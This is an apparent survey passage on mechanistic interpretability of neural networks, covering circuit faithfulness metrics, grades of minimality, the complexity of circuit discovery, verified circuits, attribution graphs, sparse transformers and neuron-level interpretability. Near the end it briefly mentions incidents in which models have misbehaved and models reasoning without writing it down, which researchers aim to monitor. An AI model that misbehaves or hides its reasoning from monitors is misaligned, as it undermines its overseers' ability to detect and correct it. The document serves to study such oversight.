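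Miller and colleagues list six choices in an ablation experiment and found that seven earlier studies had all made different combinations of them. They then varied the test of the indirect object circuit, whose original score was 87%:

- Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the average to nearly 150%, meaning that the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full network did.
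- Resampling instead of using the mean lowered the score.
- Ablating heads at every token position, not just those outside the specified circuit, also lowered it.
- Computing the mean from more sentences raised it. According to *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, their LessWrong post about the paper, about four sentences were enough to reproduce the 87%.
- Taking the percentage for each sentence before averaging, instead of dividing one average by another, raised it substantially.

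The first item matters most because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. This left every connection between the kept heads intact, even those outside the circuit, such as the connections from previous token heads to name movers. The 87% figure therefore applies to a larger circuit than the one they described.

Scores also varied widely between sentences, with some above 10,000%. Scores this large can arise when the denominator, the network's own logit difference, is close to zero. But the middle half of the scores also spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit differed from the network on many individual sentences even though it matched on average.

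Later work has confirmed this and made scores easier to compare. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the inputs where a circuit diverges most from its network, and found that the indirect object circuit failed on ordinary sentences from its own task. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits found by attribution patching scored at least 0.3 higher on sentences that name the giver first ("John and Mary … John gave") than on those that name the giver second, whichever order the search had used. Miller and colleagues had seen a difference in the same direction. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues fixes the contrast inputs and the measure, so its scores can rank methods, though they still depend on those choices. For instance, if the contrast sentence replaces a name with a random one, the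 task becomes choosing the right name over a random name.

### From a circuit to a high-level model

In causal abstraction, a circuit is a high-level model produced by marginalisation alone, which drops variables but doesn't merge variables or values. The 26 heads still compute with vectors of 64 numbers each, and the circuit doesn't describe what those numbers stand for any more briefly.

An ablation is an intervention on the dropped variables. Under Beckers and Halpern's strict rule, setting a dropped variable corresponds to doing nothing in the high-level model, so the commuting condition requires the output to stay the same. A sufficiency test checks this for all the dropped variables at once, but only at the values the experimenter chose. It also measures only the output, so it may miss changes in how the components inside the circuit behave.

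The completeness criterion extends the test to interventions on the variables that the circuit keeps. Researchers ablate the same components in the network and in the circuit, then compare the results. This is the commuting condition applied to average logit differences instead of full states. On this reading, the gap of 3.09 is a lower bound on the worst-case error of the indirect object circuit as an approximate abstraction.

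None of these tests can show what a component computes. In the network that finds the larger of two numbers, ablation gives the same circuit whether y₁ and y₂ record which number is larger or how far apart the numbers are. Only the swaps between inputs could distinguish these interpretations.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the four S-inhibition heads, which could steer the name movers away from the repeated name itself or from the position where it first appeared. They replaced the heads' outputs with those from altered sentences. Changing the names at random but keeping their positions lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Keeping the repeated name but reversing the position signal lowered it to −0.99. Across all six combinations, the result was close to

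logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and the name variable is 0 for a random name. The heads therefore carry both kinds of information, and position has more than twice the effect. This is the beginning of a high-level model, with two variables in place of four heads.

Explaining what a circuit's components do is the hardest step to automate. ACDC and its successors find the edges, but *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that this explanation still largely requires human analysis, and proposes a benchmark for AI agents that attempt it. Bhaskar and colleagues examined only a small region of their CodeLlama circuit and offered a conjecture about what it does.

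## Grades of minimality and the cost of proving them

Researchers often describe a circuit as minimal, but they do not all mean the same thing. Wang and colleagues meant that every head in the circuit matters once some of the others are gone. Stricter definitions ask whether the circuit would still work with fewer parts. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out four of these. Each assumes a pass-or-fail test of sufficiency, for example that the circuit's output stays within some tolerance of the network's. A circuit that passes is:

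- quasi-minimal if there is at least one part whose removal makes it fail
- locally minimal if removing any single part makes it fail
- subset-minimal if removing any part or combination of parts makes it fail
- cardinally minimal if no circuit in the network passes with fewer parts.

### Six parts that compute one bit

Hadad and colleagues separate the grades with a toy network. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and it combines six parts by XOR (written ⊕), which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

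v₁ = x₂
v₂ = v₃ = x₁
v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

The parts v₂ and v₃ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, so the network outputs x₂. A circuit passes the test if the XOR of its parts equals x₂ on all four inputs.

| Circuit | Highest grade | Why it fails the next grade |
|---|---|---|
| v₁, v₆ | Quasi-minimal | v₁ still works without v₆ |
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | Locally minimal | v₁ still works without v₂ and v₃ |
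| v₂, v₄ | Subset-minimal | v₁ does the same job with one part |
| v₁ | Cardinally minimal | – |

Hadad and colleagues use the circuit v₁ to v₅ for the first row and state that it meets no stricter definition. But it is locally minimal, because removing any one of its five parts changes the output.

In the earlier network with two identical sub-circuits, Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion requires both, but the pair is not even quasi-minimal, because the other sub-circuit still works when any one part is removed. A circuit in a redundant network therefore can't be both complete and minimal under any of the four grades.

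### Stopping too early

Suppose we shrink the XOR network one part at a time, as the greedy method ACDC does, starting from v₆. Removing v₆ changes nothing, so we leave it out. Removing v₅ leaves v₄ with nothing to cancel it, so we put v₅ back. The same happens with v₄, v₃ and v₂, and v₁ is essential. The search ends with five parts although v₁ alone would be enough, and repeating it doesn't remove any more. A network of ReLU units can have the same problem. If the output is ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, we can remove the first two terms together but neither of them alone.

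Repeated passes through the network always end in a locally minimal circuit, and the number of tests grows at most with the square of the number of parts. A much quicker search guarantees only quasi-minimality. It lists the parts in some order, removes the first half and tests what is left, then keeps halving the range until it finds a point in the list where removing one more part causes a failure. In the XOR network, this search takes two tests and returns all six parts, of which only v₁ is known to be essential.

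If the test is monotone, meaning that adding parts to a circuit that passes never makes it fail, one-at-a-time removal needs to try each part only once to reach a subset-minimal circuit. The search keeps a part only when the circuit fails without it. Any smaller circuit that lacks this part is contained in the one that failed, so it fails too.

The XOR test isn't monotone, because v₁ passes alone but fails when v₂ is added. Tests on real circuits can also be non-monotone. In the indirect object task, the 13-head circuit came closer to GPT-2's score than the 26-head circuit that contains it. If the tolerance is set between the two circuits' gaps from GPT-2's score, the smaller circuit passes and the larger one fails.

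Hadad and colleagues prove that a sufficiently demanding test is monotone, meaning that a circuit that passes will still pass when parts are added to it. The circuit must match the network on every input in one region, even when the removed parts take any values they could have on inputs from a second region that contains the first. Adding a part to the circuit only narrows that part's permitted values to its value for the current input, which was already permitted.

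The proof also assumes that any values the network's parts can take separately can occur together on some input. Ordinary networks often violate this assumption. In the equality network, x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ can't both be positive, so no input activates both of the first two hidden units. Hadad and colleagues do not report checking this condition in their experiments, so the guarantee of subset-minimality may not cover the circuits they found.

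With a monotone test, we can also find the smallest circuit without trying every subset. Suppose a network needs part a and at least one of b and c. Removing a breaks it, and so does removing b and c together, so Hadad and colleagues call {a} and {b, c} blocking sets. Every working circuit must contain a member of each blocking set, and the smallest collection of parts that does so is a cardinally minimal circuit. Here, that is either a with b or a with c. If we know only some of the blocking sets, the same calculation gives a lower bound on the size of any circuit that passes the test.

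### Which questions are hard

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study how the computation needed to find a circuit grows with the size of the network. They use fully connected ReLU networks, and a sufficient circuit must give the right output when the other neurons are absent. They count a problem as tractable if the computation needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. A proposed answer to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but nobody knows a tractable way to find one, and most computer scientists believe there is no such way. NP-hard problems are at least as difficult as NP-complete ones.

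| Task | For a given input | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit with at most u neurons | NP-complete | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Find a subset-minimal circuit with at most u neurons | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a subset-minimal circuit of any size | Open | Open |
| Find a quasi-minimal circuit of any size | Tractable | Open |
| Find at most u neurons whose ablation changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
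| Find at most u neurons that include one from every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The problems in the right-hand column are harder because even checking a proposed circuit means ruling out a failure on every input. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this difference in difficulty partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a dataset are not faithful elsewhere.

The proof for the first entry in the table shows that finding small circuits is NP-hard by reducing the clique problem to it. A clique is a set of points in a graph that are all joined to one another, and finding cliques of a given size k is known to be NP-hard. Given any graph, the proof builds a four-layer network with one neuron for each point and one for each link. A link's neuron is active only if the neurons for both of its endpoints are present, and the output requires k(k − 1)/2 active links, the number in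 a clique of k points. A sufficient circuit with only k point neurons and k(k − 1)/2 link neurons therefore exists exactly when the graph contains a clique of k points.

This network has only four layers, one input and one output, so the problem is no easier in general for shallow networks. Restricting the search to small circuits doesn't help either. On standard assumptions, no tractable method can guarantee finding a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or arbitrarily close to its size in percentage terms.

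Some useful problems remain tractable, such as finding neurons that respond strongly to every example of a concept and weakly to every counterexample, or finding a quasi-minimal set of activations to patch. Checking whether a behaviour survives the ablation of any few neurons from a chosen set is also feasible if the set is small. Finding a locally minimal circuit is tractable too, at least for a given input, because each test in the repeated search is then a single run of the network.

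Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC does well because it is suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which can contain many unnecessary parts. That would also explain why its results vary so much between tasks and settings.

These are worst-case results, so they don't show that any particular trained network is hard to analyse. Programs that solve NP-complete problems often work well in practice, and researchers could translate the given-input versions into a form these programs accept. Trained networks might also have some structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this.

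### Proofs that cover a region

We can check a claim over a region of inputs, which covers more than a few samples but less than every possible input. An example is the set of images in which every pixel is within ε of its value in a given image. A region contains infinitely many inputs, so we can't test them one by one, but a neural-network verifier can cover them all. We give the verifier a network, a region and a definition of a bad output. It either proves that no input in the region produces a bad output, finds an input that might, or runs out of time.

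Verifiers use the range of each input to calculate bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer. ReLU units are hard to bound tightly when their input could be positive or negative, because the function is flat for negative inputs and sloped for positive ones. The verifier that Hadad and colleagues use, α,β-CROWN, bounds such units with straight lines. If the resulting bounds on the output are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately.

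To compare a circuit with its network, Hadad and colleagues join two copies of the network into one larger network. They leave one copy intact and, in the other, fix everything outside the circuit at a constant, such as zero. Both copies receive the same input, and the result counts as bad if their outputs differ by more than a tolerance δ.

The earlier network for the larger of two numbers illustrates this. It outputs ½(y₁ + y₂ + y₃), and on (5, 3) the unit y₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) is 0, so if we test only that input, we can drop y₂. If each input can vary by up to ε = 1, x₂ never exceeds x₁, so dropping y₂ is still safe. If ε = 2, the region includes (3, 5), where the full network outputs 5 but the circuit without y₂ outputs 4. With a tolerance of 0.5, the verifier could certify this circuit for ε up to at most 1.5.

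To test a region of patched values, the circuit runs on a fixed input while the complete copy of the network runs on any other input in the region and supplies the values for the removed parts. This is like resampling from every nearby input at once. A version with three copies tests a region of inputs and a region of patched values together.

### Circuits that fail nearby

Hadad and colleagues tested four small vision networks. In three of them, the parts are filters, sets of weights that scan an image for a local pattern. Each circuit had to account for three images, which came from the same class in the classification tasks. The researchers removed one part at a time, checking the circuit either on the three images alone or, with the verifier, on the whole region around them. They set removed parts to zero in every test. The table gives averages.

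| Task | Parts | ε | Size, images only | Share that hold over the region | Size, verified | Time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 0.001 | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 0.015 | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 0.005 | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

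Checking only the images took less than a second, but between about half and nine tenths of the resulting circuits failed somewhere in the region. The image changes that cause these failures are tiny. In Hadad and colleagues' CIFAR-10 example, the altered image is almost indistinguishable from the original. Verified circuits hold over the whole region by construction, and on average needed only one to three more parts.

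How much verification enlarges a circuit depends on the size of the region. At ε = 0.05 on the digits, none of the circuits chosen from the images held across the region, and the verified circuits kept 28.8 of the 34 neurons. At ε = 0.01 on the taxiing task, the verified circuits kept 7.9 of the 8 filters, which is nearly the whole network and so explains very little.

The tolerance is also generous. The test limits the change in the correct class's logit to 2 for digits and objects and to 5 for traffic signs, but it does not check the other classes, so a certified circuit could still predict a different class. On the digits, Hadad and colleagues also tried a test that requires the correct class to stay ahead of the runner-up. Circuits chosen from the images were then much smaller, averaging 5.2 neurons, and 73% of them held over the region. The verified circuits averaged 12.0 neurons.

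Results were similar for patched values. Depending on the task, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation held when the removed parts took any value from the region. These figures exclude cases where the verifier timed out, which made up 31% of the total for CIFAR-10. The verified CIFAR-10 circuits kept 65.6 of 72 filters on average and took an hour and a half each.

On the digits, though, the verified circuits were smaller than those found with zero ablation (17.0 neurons against 20.0), because values from nearby images disturb the network less than zeros do. When the region shrinks to a single image, the patched values are the same as the original ones, so even an empty circuit passes. In a separate experiment that combined both kinds of region, the search once returned an empty circuit. A verified circuit may therefore be small only because the test barely changed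 the patched values.

That experiment also measured how close the circuits came to the smallest possible size on 50 individual digit images. Finding all blocking sets of up to three neurons took thousands of verifier calls per image. Some circuits found by one-at-a-time removal matched the resulting lower bound, so they would be the smallest possible if the test is monotone.

These methods are still far from working on language models. Verifiers can now handle some vision networks with a million parameters, but transformers remain difficult. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that verification and proof methods for circuits still work only on small models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) studies circuits rather than whole language models. It uses solvers to check whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a short program on every input in a stated domain, or to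 find a counterexample.

Another option is to prove something weaker. *Certified Circuits* runs an existing discovery method on many random subsets of the data and leaves out neurons whose selection is unstable. This guarantees that limited changes to the dataset would not alter which neurons the circuit includes. The weaker guarantee can be proved for larger image models, but it doesn't show that the circuit matches the network on nearby inputs.

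### Minimal reasons and minimal causes

Minimal sufficient sets have a longer history in work on inputs. An abductive explanation of a classification is a set of input features whose values guarantee that classification, whatever values the other features take. The set must also be minimal, so removing any feature loses the guarantee. For example, when P, Q and R are all true, the output of "(P and Q) or R" has two abductive explanations, R alone and P with Q. P with R also guarantees the output, but it is not an abductive explanation because P is superfluous.

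Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026), in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, compute minimal explanations for networks whose neurons either fire or don't. They write the network as a causal model made of logical formulas, then use a solver to find a minimal set of pixels whose values guarantee the network's choice of digit. These explanations can't include a completely irrelevant pixel, whereas those from SHAP, a popular method that scores each feature's contribution, can.

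Abductive explanations are easier to shrink than circuits because the test is monotone, meaning that fixing one more feature never undoes a guarantee. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding the smallest explanation is still NP-hard, even for networks with one hidden layer. Abductive explanations also depend only on a network's inputs and outputs, so two networks that compute the same function by different algorithms have the same explanations.

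We can also ask for a single set of inputs that determines the answer in every case. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) does this for a digit classifier that reads an image as 16 blocks. Eleven blocks were enough to determine the classifier's answers on 510 test images, but 15 were necessary when every combination of block values was possible. Simas proves that if all combinations are possible, there is only one subset-minimal set, so it is also the smallest. If some combinations cannot occur, there may be several subset-minimal sets, as in the earlier puzzle where two inputs always matched and either could replace the other.

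Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl use minimality to define the actual cause of a particular event. In Halpern's 2015 version, a set of facts is a cause if it meets three conditions. First, the facts and the event all occurred. Second, changing those facts, perhaps while holding some others as they were, would have prevented the event. Third, no smaller subset of those facts meets the first two conditions. Without the third condition, a form of subset-minimality, a dropped match and somebody's sneeze could together count as the cause of a fire.

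Actual causes and abductive explanations differ for "(P and Q) or R". When all three inputs are true, changing any one of them leaves the formula true. Changing P and R together makes it false, as does changing Q and R, so these pairs are the actual causes among the inputs. Changing all three also makes it false, but that set is not minimal. Each of the two causes contains one member of each abductive explanation, just as each working circuit contains a member of every blocking set.

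## How small explanations are in trained language models

Published explanations of language models range in size from nine connections to hundreds of thousands of neurons. Much of that range comes from what researchers chose to count and how much of the model's behaviour they set out to explain. For example, Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that identify indirect objects, but they kept all the MLP layers running and didn't count them. To interpret an explanation's size, we need to know the unit counted, the behaviour explained, how much of that behaviour the explanation recovers, and which uncounted parts of the model kept running.

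### Circuits made of learned features

The sum of a sparse autoencoder's features never exactly matches the original activation vector, and the difference is called the error term. To find a circuit, researchers estimate each feature's effect on the output, as in attribution patching, then keep the features with the largest estimated effects and set the rest to their average values.

Samuel Marks and colleagues built circuits of this kind for subject–verb agreement, where a model should continue "The parents" with "are", not "is". Their method needs thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges to explain a model's behaviour, according to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*.

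Node counts can also understate the size of such a circuit. Under the usual test, an error term enters the circuit as a single node if its estimated effect is large enough. In Llama-3.1-8B, an error term in the residual stream is a vector of 4,096 numbers that nobody has interpreted. A 200-node circuit with ten of these error terms would contain 40,960 uninterpreted numbers in addition to 190 features we can try to name.

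### One behaviour in several units

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared different units on subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. They used four sentence templates, the longest of which produces sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like". For each template, they chose the circuit using 300 pairs of sentences and tested it on 40 new pairs. The share of the behaviour recovered is

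share = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

where F is again the average logit difference, here between the right and wrong verb forms, M is the whole model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with every candidate unit ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1. They also ablated the circuit and kept everything else, which should bring the score down to 0.

About 200 MLP neurons came close to perfect on both tests. Llama has 458,752 MLP neurons at each token position, and the same neuron at two positions counts as two of the 200. The attention heads kept running and are not included in the count.

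Neurons looked like a much worse unit in earlier comparisons because those comparisons measured the output of the MLP instead of the neurons inside it. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. If the vector is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and the activation is 2, the neuron adds (1, −1, 1, 1). Describing this contribution takes one number if we count neurons but four if we count output coordinates, and up to 4,096 in Llama. Counting neurons instead of output coordinates made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

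Autoencoder features still did somewhat better than neurons until Arora and colleagues changed how they estimated each unit's effect. Their method, RelP, holds the attention weights and other non-linear parts of the model at the values they take on the current input. The rest of the model is then linear, so one backward pass scores every neuron. With these scores, neurons and features gave circuits of about the same size, and the neuron circuits had no error terms. The features came from one published set of autoencoders, so features from better autoencoders might still do better than neurons.

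Explanations need far more connections than neurons. Starting from the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores, Arora and colleagues needed on the order of 100,000 edges to recover just over 80% of the behaviour. A list of coarser components can be short but hide a lot of irrelevant detail. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025) found that many neurons inside components identified as important using coarser methods made no difference to the task.

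Arora and colleagues traced how a language model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. An automatic method returned 257 neurons. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the groups, scaling the activations up or down changed the model's first choice of answer, usually in the expected way. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for instance, made it name the capital of another state. This is good evidence that these neurons affect the answer, but the experiment didn't test whether the 23 could produce the answer without the other 234.

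### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph describes how a model arrived at one token of its output on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the method at Anthropic and applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that imitates the model's MLP layers using sparse features. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to all later ones.
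2. Run the prompt through the model with these features in place of the MLPs. Fix the attention patterns at their original values, and add an error node wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output.
3. Calculate how much each active feature, input token and error node contributes to later features and to the output.
4. Prune the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output.

Without the error nodes, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, with 10 million features, gave the same next token as the original model on 50% of prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only prompts that the model got right with less than 80% confidence. With the error nodes, the output matches exactly on every prompt because they supply whatever the transcoder misses, so an exact match is not evidence that the graph is right.

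Before pruning, a graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges, leaving hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges in many cases. Ameisen and colleagues show how size trades off against coverage for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
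| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures how much of the input to the graph's important nodes comes from features and tokens in the graph, as opposed to error nodes and nodes that pruning removed. Calculating it involves no ablation, so it isn't comparable to the share Arora and colleagues measured. It also counts partial explanations. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence that we can trace back to the prompt without meeting an error node. The shares accounted for multiply along a path, so if each step accounts for 80% of its input, two steps account for 64%. One unpruned graph had a completeness score of 0.80 but a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement score was probably lower because paths through such graphs are longer (3.7 steps on average in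 one example, against 2.3).

Cross-layer features shorten the paths partly by changing the causal structure. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the layer-by-layer version contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version merged them all into features in the first layer. The cross-layer version is easier to read, but it misrepresents the mechanism if the original model builds up the signal over several layers.

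Ameisen and colleagues tested for such mismatches by making the same changes to the original model and to the version with transcoder features. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers. The commuting condition holds exactly when there is no intervention, but less closely as an intervention's effects spread through the layers.

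The diagrams that people read are smaller still, because researchers group related features by hand and leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features that recognise a maths problem. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams account for. In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers reported that they gained satisfying insight from the graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

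### Training a model to have small circuits

Another option is to train a model so that its circuits are small. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes language models trained on Python code. The models start with all their weights in use, and training gradually forces most of those weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

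The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, they learned a mask that kept as few nodes as possible while holding the average loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. They set every other node to its average over the training data. They measured circuit size mainly by the number of edges, meaning non-zero weights between the nodes kept. At any given loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicts Python equally well. Some of this reduction may follow directly from the training method, since a dense model has nearly every possible edge.

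The smallest published circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and it does this almost perfectly. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. We can describe this circuit as one MLP layer and one attention head, as four parts (two neurons and two channels of the head), or as 12 nodes and 9 edges if we also count every point where a part reads from or writes to the residual stream.

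The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day per circuit. One circuit counts how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. This explanation implies that a long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and it did so in both the complete sparse model and dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than a good sufficiency score because the prediction concerned inputs outside the original task.

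Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. The researchers could not get beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they don't expect the method to reach frontier models. They also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned maps between the two sets of activations. Changing the "quote type" signal in a sparse model then changed which quotation mark the dense model gave the higher probability. This suggests that the two models share a variable, but it isn't evidence that the dense model's circuit is equally small.

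Even single weights can be interpretable in sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

### From one template to ordinary text

Narrow tasks produce small circuits partly because mean ablation keeps everything the sentences in a template share, such as the fact that a verb comes next. Scoring only the difference between "is" and "are" also ignores the other tokens the model has to rule out. The circuit then only has to carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

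In the sparse models, an explanation of a narrow task can leave out most of the connections of the parts involved. The four parts of the quotation mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. The six channels in the nesting circuit have 283 connections, while the simplified diagram of that circuit has 4 edges. To explain what these parts do across all Python code, we would have to account for the other connections too.

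Features can also be specific to a few prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Combining the graphs for several prompts would therefore keep adding features even though the output is the same. In the 18-layer model, they found 2,931 features that are prominent in two-digit addition, which people can describe in a sentence.

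Researchers can measure how many neurons a model needs to keep its predictions on ordinary text almost unchanged. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many MLP blocks. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in each token's chosen blocks to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

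inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold.

| Dense model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
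| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

OLMo 7B and Granite 8B are about the size of the Llama model that needed only 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement, but they need at least 500 times as many for a single token of ordinary text. The comparison isn't exact, because inneratom-ai kept the neurons with the strongest activations rather than those with the largest effect on the output, and set the others to zero instead of their averages. Both choices probably increase the count. The task matters too, because the model has to predict whole distributions over the next token in all kinds of text, not just choose between two verbs.

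The 92.2% figure also depends on which neurons count as in use. Tigges and colleagues left one block untouched because it processes every token. According to inneratom-ai, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule, not 7.8%, if this block is included. Ranking all the active neurons together reduces this to 12%.

In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) also compare a subgraph's output with the model's full output rather than with a choice between two options. They find two distinct phases of computation in a variety of models, so a single subgraph size may not describe every part of the computation equally well.

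### Is the remainder noise?

Omitted activations can be important even if leaving them out raises the average loss only slightly. Suppose a model's loss is 2 nats per token, so that a 2.9% rise is 0.058. If this rise is spread evenly, the probability of each correct token falls by about 6%, which hardly matters. If it all falls on one token in 100, the loss for those tokens rises by 5.8 and their probability drops by a factor of about 330. The omitted activations would then be essential for predicting those few tokens. We can tell these cases apart only by looking at how the rise in loss is distributed across tokens.

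Attribution graphs certainly leave out some of the model's computation. They take attention patterns as given, so they can't show why a head attended where it did. For example, Haiku answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced this answer to a feature that marks the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The graphs also include only active features, so by default they miss cases where it matters that one feature has switched another off. Ameisen and colleagues found this in questions about famous people, where recognising the name suppresses features that would otherwise make the model say it can't answer.

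Error nodes are harder to judge. The version without them chose a different next token on half the prompts, so the errors clearly affect the output, but random noise of the same size might do so too. Haiku's refusal of a prompt that used scrambled letters to ask for malware is better evidence. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, and nobody could trace the refusal back through them. The model must have extracted something from that text to refuse, so at least some of the error probably contains information that the features didn't capture. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the transcoder does badly on such text because it is unlike typical prompts.

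### Should the aim be a complete explanation?

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from complete reverse-engineering to practical goals. Anthropic's team has since made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so researchers need other ways to monitor them. Another is that researchers need to investigate incidents in which models have misbehaved. These reasons make the work urgent, but they would apply even if complete reverse-engineering were possible. The size of the explanations is stronger evidence against it. The OpenAI researchers expect their own method to produce extremely large and complicated circuits for complex behaviour in more capable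 models, and they concede that some of this behaviour may have no simple description.

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is much more optimistic. The field turned to sparse autoencoders largely because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Many researchers attributed this to superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by mixing them together. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that the classic examples of such neurons were misread. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons in an earlier model interpretable.

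Cammarata describes the 90% figure as a rough estimate from preliminary audits. It depends on how weak an activation has to be before we ignore it and on what we count as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Knowing this history, we can see how the stages are related, but someone who knew only the first would not have predicted the last.

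Tigges and colleagues provide a stricter test by checking whether a written description predicts what a neuron does. AI agents wrote the descriptions. In a fairly easy test, another model used them to distinguish text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the model estimated a neuron's strong activations token by token, and these estimates repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

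In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied what neurons add to a model's output. They describe a Llama neuron that adds "John" in response to two seemingly unrelated inputs, a mention of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and a question about the fourth Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these neurons represent related concepts. A fact may therefore have no short explanation even when it can be read from the neurons.

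*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests whether neurons are useful in practice. It reports that selected neurons detect harmful text better than keyword searches do, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using selected neurons to steer a model's behaviour works about as well as using trained methods. Neurons can therefore serve the practical aims that Google DeepMind and Anthropic now favour, even if nobody ever explains a whole model.

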